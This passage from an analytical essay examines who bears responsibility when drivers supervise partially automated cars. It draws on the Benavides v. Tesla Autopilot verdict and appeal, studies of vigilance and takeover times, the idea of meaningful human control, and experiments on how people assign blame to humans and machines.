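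*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, a 2025 study from Delft University of Technology by Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a more capable system then in limited release. It applied a philosophical standard with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to behave as the relevant people have reason to expect. "Tracing" requires at least one person who both understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does. McGee accepted moral responsibility but did not understand what the car could do, so the tracing condition was only half met. The tracking condition was not met because the car did not brake as he expected.

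The interviews suggest that his case is not isolated. Suryana and colleagues found that users followed safety instructions inconsistently, which made it harder to assign responsibility clearly. Compliance also varied with drivers' confidence and the system they were using. The researchers recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so ordinary owners may well have a poorer understanding of their role. Tesla was also blunter with the Beta users than it had been in McGee's manual, warning them that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

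### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark and looking for a phone, with his foot on the accelerator. Sensors registered his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. He had driven this road dozens of times, and each time the car had stopped at the sign only because he braked. In Tesla's view, a car that keeps going while its driver presses the accelerator is responding to his command, and a manufacturer is not liable for the harm that reckless drivers cause.

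The plaintiffs didn't deny that McGee had been reckless, but they argued that three faults in Tesla's design had made such recklessness more likely.

One criticism was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road. Tesla could have prevented this with geofencing, which limits a system to approved roads on a map. Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. It said the CT6 needed geofencing because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla thought a map would add little to Autopilot, which relied on cameras and lane markings.

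Another was the way Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often reset Autopilot by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have led to another. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Uber had likewise recorded its safety drivers but seldom looked at the recordings.

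Tesla answered that a sensor in the steering wheel was normal for the time, that only four cars then used a camera to watch the driver, and that McGee was holding the wheel anyway. McGee was therefore doing one thing the car required of him, but his case also shows that a driver could satisfy the sensor while looking at the floor.

The plaintiffs' remaining complaint was that the car had detected the Tahoe and done nothing. Tesla said the detection came from a "shadow mode" that only collected data for future features and could not steer or brake. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. Making it react to objects outside the lane would have caused cars to brake for hazards that did not exist, putting them at risk of being hit from behind. Tesla also tested the top-rated cars of that year and said none could have avoided the collision.

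The plaintiffs therefore had a problem with causation. Automatic braking for the Tahoe was the change most likely to have saved Benavides Leon, but apparently no car on sale could have done it in those conditions. Geofencing and driver-facing cameras existed, but whether either would have helped depends on what McGee would have done with it in place. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

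Still, a driver who has to steer for himself on a dark road has a strong reason not to lean down for a phone. If Tesla had locked McGee out for good after, say, his tenth strikeout, he would have been driving without Autopilot that night. The jury's view that Tesla contributed seems reasonable to me on this evidence, though it is a judgement about probabilities and another jury could have decided otherwise.

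Bloom had let the case go to trial for related reasons. She wrote that McGee could admit to driving unsafely without being the only one responsible, especially since he had testified that he thought Autopilot would prevent a crash. Stempel (2025) reported that she also let the claim about inadequate warnings proceed, partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a touchscreen manual. Tesla replied that better warnings in the manual would have changed nothing, because McGee never opened it. This is a good argument about causation, but it is awkward for Tesla's wider position, because the manual was also where the company had told him which roads to use.

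Bloom dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation, but Tesla's publicity still reached the jury. Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Bloom allowed some of Musk's statements about Autopilot as evidence of that expectation, so it did not matter for this purpose whether McGee had heard them.

### From $129 million to $243 million

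In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million was for Angulo. The jury also held Tesla alone liable for $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

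| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One parent | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| The other parent | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| **Compensatory damages** | **$129 million** | **$42.57 million (33%)** |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million (all) |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | | **$242.57 million** |

Tesla could have paid much less. Condon reported that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and that the company refused.

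McGee's 67 per cent comes to $86.43 million, but the verdict did not require anyone to pay it, because Tesla owed only its own share and McGee was not a defendant. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, as Fortune (2025) reported when the trial began. He therefore paid an amount agreed before the jury decided his share of the fault.

### What the percentages measure

Comparative fault divides damages among the parties responsible for a harm. Jurors typically consider how badly each party behaved and how strongly that behaviour contributed to the harm, then assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. They have no formula for combining the two factors. In this case they also had to compare two unlike things, McGee's carelessness and Tesla's strict liability for a defect in the car.

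The shares of 33 and 67 per cent don't measure causation. If the jury was right that a defect in the car was necessary for the crash, then the crash would not have happened without both the defect and McGee's lapse.

The jury's percentages don't measure how much blame anyone deserves, either, because blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total. Two slightly careless people can each get 50 per cent, and so can two reckless people. If the jury had also been asked about whoever maintains the junction and had given them 10 per cent, McGee's and Tesla's combined share would have had to shrink, even though neither would have behaved any better.

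How much Tesla owes when a driver shares the fault depends on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. If McGee had been the one injured and the jury had still found him 67 per cent at fault, Tesla would have owed him nothing in most states, because they bar a driver with that much of the fault from collecting damages.

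The punitive award comes closer to a statement of blame, and the jury didn't divide it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla after finding the driver primarily responsible. Those decisions are consistent, since a company can behave very badly in a case where someone else behaved worse. The better objection is that Florida requires plaintiffs to prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. Tesla argues that a company following industry standards can't be guilty of either.

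It is also unclear why the jury awarded the $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla had hidden data from the crash, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Bloom ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages. Afterwards, one of the plaintiffs' experts told a reporter that she thought the jury had imposed them because of a cover-up. If she is right, part of the sum was punishment for what Tesla did after Benavides Leon died, rather than for its role in her death.

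### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to find for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to strike out the punitive damages or cut them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States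 of America* (2026), filed the same day with three other business groups, makes a similar argument. It adds that ordinary consumers would not expect a car to take back control while they are steering and accelerating it themselves.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The amount Tesla has to pay could vary greatly depending on the outcome.

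| If the appeals court… | Tesla owes |
| --- | --- |
| Upholds the whole verdict | $242.57 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170.28 million |
| Caps them at the same amount as that share | $85.14 million |
| Strikes them out | $42.57 million |
| Finds for Tesla | Nothing |

The second row depends on how the court reads a Florida statute that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded". If that means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the punitive award is well within it. If it means Tesla's 33 per cent share, the limit is $127.71 million. Tesla argues for the smaller base because a company with 1 per cent of the fault for a $300,000 loss could otherwise face $900,000 in punitive damages on top of its $3,000 share of the loss. But McGee's recklessness doesn't make Tesla's conduct any better,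 so it isn't obvious why it should lower the limit on Tesla's punitive damages.

The punitive damages look more likely to be overturned than the finding that Tesla was 33 per cent at fault. In *Tesla v. Banner*, decided in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the estate of someone killed in another Autopilot crash seek punitive damages. It noted that Tesla's features were state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom considered that case different because it appeared to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it, or that other manufacturers had avoided it. Tesla says the estate had offered such evidence.

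### When the supervisor presses the pedal

Tesla mainly argued that McGee had stopped supervising Autopilot and was simply driving. Two criminal cases help test that argument, because one driver did not intervene in the automated system and the other, according to investigators, overrode it completely.

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had registered a hand on the wheel, and the car's data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

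The other crash happened in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. Michael David Butler, 44, was making a food delivery when his Model 3 crashed into a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who lived there. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told paramedics that the car was on Autopilot and police that it was in Full Self-Driving mode. He said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". The car had reached 73 mph, more than twice the speed limit, and nobody had touched the brake in the minute before the crash. A Tesla executive said that Butler had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB later found the same and said that this "overrode" the system, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports.

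Aziz Riad was fully a supervisor, since the car was both steering and setting the speed, but prosecutors still treated him like any other driver who ran a red light. A Level 2 driver already has to watch the road and obey traffic laws, so pressing the accelerator doesn't add to those duties. It matters more for the manufacturer, because the machine is harder to blame when the human is doing more.

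If the NTSB is right about Katy, the software had little to do with the car's speed, and the crash was not a case of a supervisor failing to correct the machine. Butler could still be guilty, but manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, and a man who loses consciousness without warning, with his foot on the pedal, is not to blame as a supervisor or as a driver. In Hart's terms, he would lack capacity responsibility at that moment. Butler denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs, so the case may depend on whether he did pass out and whether he had any warning.

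McGee falls somewhere between the two. He was choosing the speed while Autosteer held the lane. Tesla had designed the car to allow this. Autopilot stayed engaged unless the driver pressed the accelerator more than 20 per cent of the way down, and McGee never did. It therefore makes more sense to ask who was in charge of each part of the driving than who was driving. McGee was in charge of the speed, while the machine was in charge of the steering under his supervision.

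Responsibility for braking is hard to assign. By keeping his foot on the accelerator, McGee had switched off the cruise control's braking. The dashboard had displayed a one-line warning about this a minute earlier, but he still believed the car would stop for an obstacle. I think a supervisor who overrides the system becomes simply the driver only if he knows, or clearly ought to know, which kinds of help he has turned off. The warning is some evidence that McGee ought to have known, but it is weaker evidence than if the car had also stopped steering.

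## Whether people can keep watch over a machine that rarely fails

Vasquez and McGee both looked away from the road when they could have kept their eyes on it. Their cases don't settle whether a supervisor can keep watching a reliable machine for hours if she tries, or whether watching is enough. Both questions matter because a supervisor deserves blame for breaching a duty only if she could have fulfilled it.

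### From radar screens to control rooms

In the Second World War, British airmen looked for German submarines on radar screens during long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They had thorough training and good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a "clock test", in which a pointer moved around a dial in single steps and observers had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers found a similar decline in many other tasks.

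In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) applied this research to industrial control rooms. She pointed out that designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, so whoever takes over in an emergency is out of practice just when the process needs unusual skill. Making operators keep a log doesn't hold their attention, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

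Bainbridge called it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults, because effective visual attention lasts only about half an hour when very little happens. That goes further than Mackworth's results, which showed a loss of only 10 per cent. But the experiments may make the supervisor's job look easier than it is, because people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and a laboratory pointer jumps far more often than a good driving system fails.

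The decline often happens because people want more evidence before they report a signal, rather than because they are less alert. Psychologists call this threshold the observer's criterion and distinguish it from sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background. In many vigilance experiments, the criterion becomes stricter while sensitivity holds steady, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. A supervisor whose machine has worked for weeks may likewise see a fault begin and wait for more proof.

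Bainbridge wanted alarms to replace human monitoring and regular practice to maintain operators' skills. For processes that can fail within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response was adequate. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Cars can also fail within seconds, but partially automated cars still rely on the driver as the final safeguard.

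### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested that defence in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Human Factors). They put 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automated driving, behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track. The car drove itself at up to 70 km/h behind a robot-controlled car. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a car, leaving the driver about three seconds before reaching it. Because of a bend in the road, the obstacle had also been briefly visible more than ten seconds before the driver reached it.

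In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car, keep their hands off the wheel and leave their phones alone. All of them looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. One looked at the middle of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared, and pressed the accelerator when a researcher then told them to brake. Nobody crashed, because in this experiment the car braked by itself.

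For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. These drivers got better instructions, and reminders whenever they looked away for too long. Sixteen read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility for safety. The other 60 took a half-hour class, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Half of these 60 also got a reminder if they let go of the wheel for more than five seconds.

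| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Hit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Eyes | Balloon car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Balloon car | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| **All** | | | **76** | **21 (28%)** |

The reminders made drivers watch the road more. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who got them had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. But neither the class nor the hands-on-wheel reminders clearly reduced crashes. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the groups were so small that only a very large effect would have been.

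Drivers who crashed usually explained that they had trusted the car. "I thought the car would steer away from the bag," one said. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined video of the same 76 drivers. All 21 who crashed reported high trust in the car, as did 25 who avoided the obstacle. None of the 26 drivers with low trust hit it. The typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

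Some of these drivers were inattentive before the final moments. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, six glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also note that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. However, 75 of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Inattention and misplaced trust probably reinforce each other.

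The crash rate of 28 per cent is not an estimate for real roads, because the participants knew they were in an experiment, had a safety driver in the car and faced a soft target. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. Drivers also rated their trust afterwards, when they knew the outcome. No group drove the route by hand, so nobody knows how many people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that a driver who is looking at a hazard with both hands on the wheel will reliably avoid it.

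### How long a takeover takes

A car with conditional automation signals the driver to take over, so the driver doesn't have to notice the danger first. The main difficulty is how long the driver takes to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

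Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning to take control, which some studies in the review judged too short for most drivers in real conditions. Recommended warning times ranged from five to 15 seconds. On average, they were six seconds longer than drivers needed for their first response, because touching the controls is only the start of handling the situation. However, drivers may mistake a much longer warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a margin.

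Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports track tests of two cars at the limits of their lane-keeping. The request to take over came an average of 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did, so a driver who waited for the request could not have responded in time.

People also differ in their ability to take over. In another 2025 study, *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the most important predictor of a successful takeover, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A driver is unlikely to know how good her working memory is, and an ordinary driving test doesn't measure it.

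This complicates the difference test. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a survey in which 86 per cent of accident analysts expected drivers to need extra reaction time after a warning message, because drivers must first understand it. The stopping distances given earlier for Vasquez and McGee assumed a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. If McGee had needed three more seconds, he would still have stopped in about 180 metres, with 305 available. If Vasquez had needed one more second, she would have stopped about 4 metres short of Herzberg. With two more, she could not have stopped in time, though she might still have slowed the car.

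### Cameras that watch the driver

McGee's Tesla checked only for a hand on the wheel. According to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), United Nations rules for newly approved systems now require the car to track the driver's gaze, or head position if the eyes aren't visible. A driver who is watching the road may then take both hands off the wheel.

Many cars on the road still rely on wheel sensors. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study that followed 14 first-time users of Autopilot for a month and recorded how often they triggered its warnings and lockouts. As the title suggests, people adapt to the limits of such systems. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla owner described forgetting to nudge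 the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and shut the system off.

A camera is a better check on attention, but letting drivers take their hands off the wheel may undo some of the benefit. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) cites evidence that drivers' eyes wander more in hands-off Level 2 cars and that they glance less often at the places that matter for safety. Other research suggests that hands-free systems can be just as safe if a camera monitors the driver's gaze. Carmakers can also keep drivers involved by letting them adjust the steering without switching the system off. In an IIHS survey, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars with this feature were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

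Cameras can't detect what a driver expects the car to do. In the Volvo experiments, a researcher in the back seat watched live video of the driver's face and followed fixed rules for when to trigger the reminders. That is close to what a good camera system does, and more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

### Three failures and how much blame they deserve

A supervisor can fail by not looking, by looking without expecting to have to act, or by acting too late.

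A supervisor who fails to watch the road is easiest to blame when she chose to look away. Research on fading attention doesn't excuse her for picking up a phone or starting a television show. She is less clearly to blame if her mind drifts after hours of watching an empty road. She could probably have avoided any particular lapse, but she may have been unable to avoid every lapse over a long shift. Whether a lapse coincides with the machine's failure is largely luck, and whoever decided how long she should watch has more control over that risk than she does.

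The drivers who looked at the bag and hit it were able to do their duty, since they could see and steer, and most people in the same position avoided it. They did not think they needed to act, because half an hour of largely faultless driving had persuaded them that the car would cope. People who check a computer's recommendations can come to accept them too readily in much the same way. Drivers who had just learned that the car did not detect objects on the road deserve some blame, but only a modest amount, because so many well-instructed people made the same mistake and a manufacturer can foresee it better than any one driver can. An owner whose only instruction is a manual on a touchscreen has a stronger excuse.

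People aren't to blame merely for acting too late, because nobody can take over in half a second. They are to blame if an earlier fault made them late, such as reading messages when they had a duty to watch. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the Volvo class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. They had been waiting for the car to act, so their delay should be judged as the result of a mistaken expectation. At Level 3, where the driver may stop watching, a response within the normal range isn't a fault, even if a faster driver would have avoided the crash.

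### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control can be used to judge the supervisor's role as well as the person in it. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that having a human somewhere in the chain of decisions is not enough. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, tracking and tracing, which Suryana and colleagues later applied to Tesla users.

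The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of relevant people, who need not include the driver. If a driver in a hurry wants to run a stop sign, a car that stops anyway is responding to the reasons of lawmakers and other road users. Either a designer or a user can satisfy the tracing condition, but the same person must both understand the system and accept moral responsibility for it.

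Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how responsibility for cars like Tesla's can fall on someone who lacks the knowledge to exercise it. The manufacturer knows the limits of the car and of human drivers, but shifts responsibility to the driver through terms and conditions. The driver accepts that responsibility but overestimates the car, or her own ability to retake control.

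Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, applied the tracking and tracing conditions to three crashes. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a truck's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The second was the Tempe crash. In the third, in California in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. None of the cars braked suitably, so all three failed the tracking condition. The researchers judged that the drivers failed the tracing condition, because understanding a system includes being able to use it properly, and research suggested that people cannot monitor as alertly as the role required. They judged that the designers failed it too, because they knew the limits but did not fully accept their own responsibility. In theory, the car could always hand control to the driver, but according to Calvert and colleagues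 there was a gap in control because the driver might not be able to take it.

This is more convincing as a criticism of the role than as a finding about the three drivers. Calvert and colleagues listed both Tesla drivers' state as unknown, but took their failure to avoid the collision as a sign that they had lacked the capacity to monitor. A capable but careless driver would have left the same evidence. Vasquez, for one, had stopped watching for reasons that had little to do with the limits of human attention. The tracking condition, as they apply it, is also so demanding that almost any crash in which the car fails to brake would breach it. The conditions are most useful before a crash, when a developer or an approval authority can still ask whether ordinary people can do the job.

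### Blame for an earlier choice

Hart's sea captain may have been too drunk to steer on the night his ship went down, but this does not excuse him, because he chose to drink. The same reply applies to the argument from inability. A supervisor who knows that her attention fades may deserve blame for accepting the role or ignoring precautions, even if she could not help the lapse itself. She deserves this blame only if she could have foreseen the danger and had a reasonable alternative. For her to be responsible for the harm as well, that alternative must be one that would probably have prevented it.

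This argument gives good reason to blame employees for failing to take precautions, but little reason to blame them for accepting the job. The shuttle attendant can leave her phone in a bag, and she can tell her employer when she is too tired to watch. If she does neither, it is fair to blame her for a lapse that follows. Refusing the work could leave her without an income, and she may reasonably assume that a company wouldn't give her a task people can't do. The employer chooses the length of the shift and the number of people in the vehicle, and can read the research on vigilance. So when the role itself is the problem, the employer is usually the one to blame for its earlier choice. In the Tempe case, the argument supports blaming both Vasquez and Uber.

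Private owners can more easily avoid the role, because on every trip they can switch the system off and drive, usually losing only some convenience. But if accepting the role were itself a fault, everyone who used partial automation as the manufacturer intended would be at fault on every trip, including the great majority on which nothing happens. It would be odd for courts or neighbours to treat ordinary use of a system as reckless when regulators have approved it for public use. Owners deserve blame for choosing to use the system when they have particular reason to expect trouble, such as being tired or having ignored repeated warnings. After his first few strikeouts, McGee had better evidence than most drivers that he was not watching reliably, and he could have stopped using Autopilot.

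The reply is weakest when the supervisor is looking but doesn't expect to act. Most people know they get bored and distracted, so they can take precautions. Few would predict that they might watch an obstacle come towards them and wait for the car to steer. Victor and colleagues taught their drivers about the car's limits but not about this human tendency, and a driver who knew of it would have less excuse for waiting.

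## Whom people blame after a shared failure

Few jurors and prosecutors who judge a supervisor have read the research on vigilance and takeover times, so they rely largely on their own sense of who was at fault. Psychologists have studied these judgments by describing crashes to people and asking them to rate how much each party was to blame, and by putting people in charge of a machine that then crashed.

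### When the driver and the car both err

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in which US residents read about a car with two drivers. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver monitored and had to intervene after a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot is like a machine driver monitored by a human. Toyota's Guardian, which can override a human driver in an emergency, is like the reverse.

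In the first three experiments, each participant read about two crashes. In one, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver swerved and killed a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver erred. In the other, the primary driver headed straight for a pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both erred. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The averages below are from the first experiment (786 people), as reported in an earlier draft by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*.

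| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Only the secondary errs: primary / secondary | Both err: primary / secondary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
| Human | Machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine | Human | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

When only one driver erred, participants gave that driver more than 80 blame points and the other about 20, whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine. When both erred, humans got between 73 and 78 points whoever their partner was. Machines got 68 or 69 beside another machine, but 53 or 57 beside a human. So when a human and a machine both erred, people were lenient towards the machine rather than especially harsh on the human, though both had done the same thing.

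These ratings had no fixed total, so participants could have given both drivers 100. Participants were lenient even when the machine was the backup, so the leniency can't be fully defended by saying that engineers can reasonably rely on a human backup.

The gap varied widely between experiments. It was about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two. In the fourth, 375 people read about the crash in a simulated news article, and the gap was 11 points. In the fifth, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people read the same kind of article, and the gap was only 2.6 points. That is weak support for Awad and colleagues' warning that juries will tend to absolve carmakers when both drivers err, and the Key Largo jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

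Other experiments had different results. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, Peng Liu and colleagues at Tianjin University found that people blamed automation and its manufacturer more for causing a crash than they blamed a human driver for causing an equivalent one. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) asked 628 people about humans and machines that acted independently in driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, regardless of whether it was human. Perhaps people excuse a machine only when a human shares its task.

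### Drivers who were less able to respond

Awad's participants read that the human decided not to intervene, so they had little reason to wonder whether the human could have prevented the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver has become less able to respond. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Everyone read about Robyn, whose car had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then encountered a situation it could not handle and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

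About 50 people read each of five versions, which differed in what Robyn was doing before the request:

- paying full attention to the car and the road
- looking for a podcast for a few seconds
- wondering briefly what to have for dinner
- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans.

Participants first rated how aware Robyn was and how able to take control. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash, again from 0 to 100.

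Participants recognised that a distracted driver is less aware and therefore less able to take over, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn, the driver. For each point less able Robyn seemed, the estimated responsibility rating fell by 0.07 points (99 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.23). At that rate, a driver who seemed 50 points less able would be rated about 3.5 points less responsible, and probably no more than 12 points less. Participants didn't shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer, and they judged Robyn about as harshly for a wandering mind as for deliberately doing something else.

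Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the research on human attention, and 201 of the 250 recruits had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. Many wrote that Robyn had chosen to use the car, had taken on the job of supervising it and should have known from the manual what that involved. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible. It is still unknown whether most people would change their minds if someone explained those limits.

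One weakness of the experiment is that distraction both reduces a driver's ability and is itself a breach of duty. A driver who chooses to look for a podcast has no better excuse than Hart's drunken captain. The researchers tried to separate the two effects with a statistical model, but it relies on participants' own judgments of Robyn's ability, which the researchers did not control. The comparison of short and long lapses is also doubtful, because the "long" daydream lasts "a few seconds" in the published text.

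In the version with an attentive driver, Robyn fulfilled the duty to watch and had only an instant to take over, but the model's estimates still imply a responsibility rating of about 70 out of 100. Participants seem to have given Robyn a duty to succeed, not just to try.

### Supervisors who judged themselves

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people acted as supervisors and rated their own responsibility. They watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a broken camera, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on the group, six, four, two or one of the actions were available, and a simulated AI system greyed out the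 rest, which it classed as unsafe.

In the first nine videos, the remaining actions always included the right one, so participants with a single option could hardly choose wrongly. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Give Me a Choice*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that they wanted everyone to experience at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and with similar statements about the system and its developer.

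People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly. Having one option also affected how far people thought they had caused the crash and how well they understood it. Ratings of the developer did not change, so the supervisors who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible instead. The paper's summary reports no change in ratings of the AI, though its results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

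Nobody in any group could have prevented the tenth crash, so nobody met the difference test. Participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one, presumably because another choice seemed as if it might have worked, which made their mistake understandable. Those with one option judged their responsibility more accurately because they could see that they had no real alternative. Every participant could also refuse to act, but refusing would not have saved the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2 per cent of all decisions.

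Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to offer them to make supervisors appear to have a say. The tenth video suggests that pseudo-choices could also make supervisors feel responsible, since two useless buttons were enough to do so. The AI's help significantly improved accuracy, and so made the drone safer, only when it left one option and the human had nothing to decide. The researchers therefore question whether the law should require human oversight of such systems.

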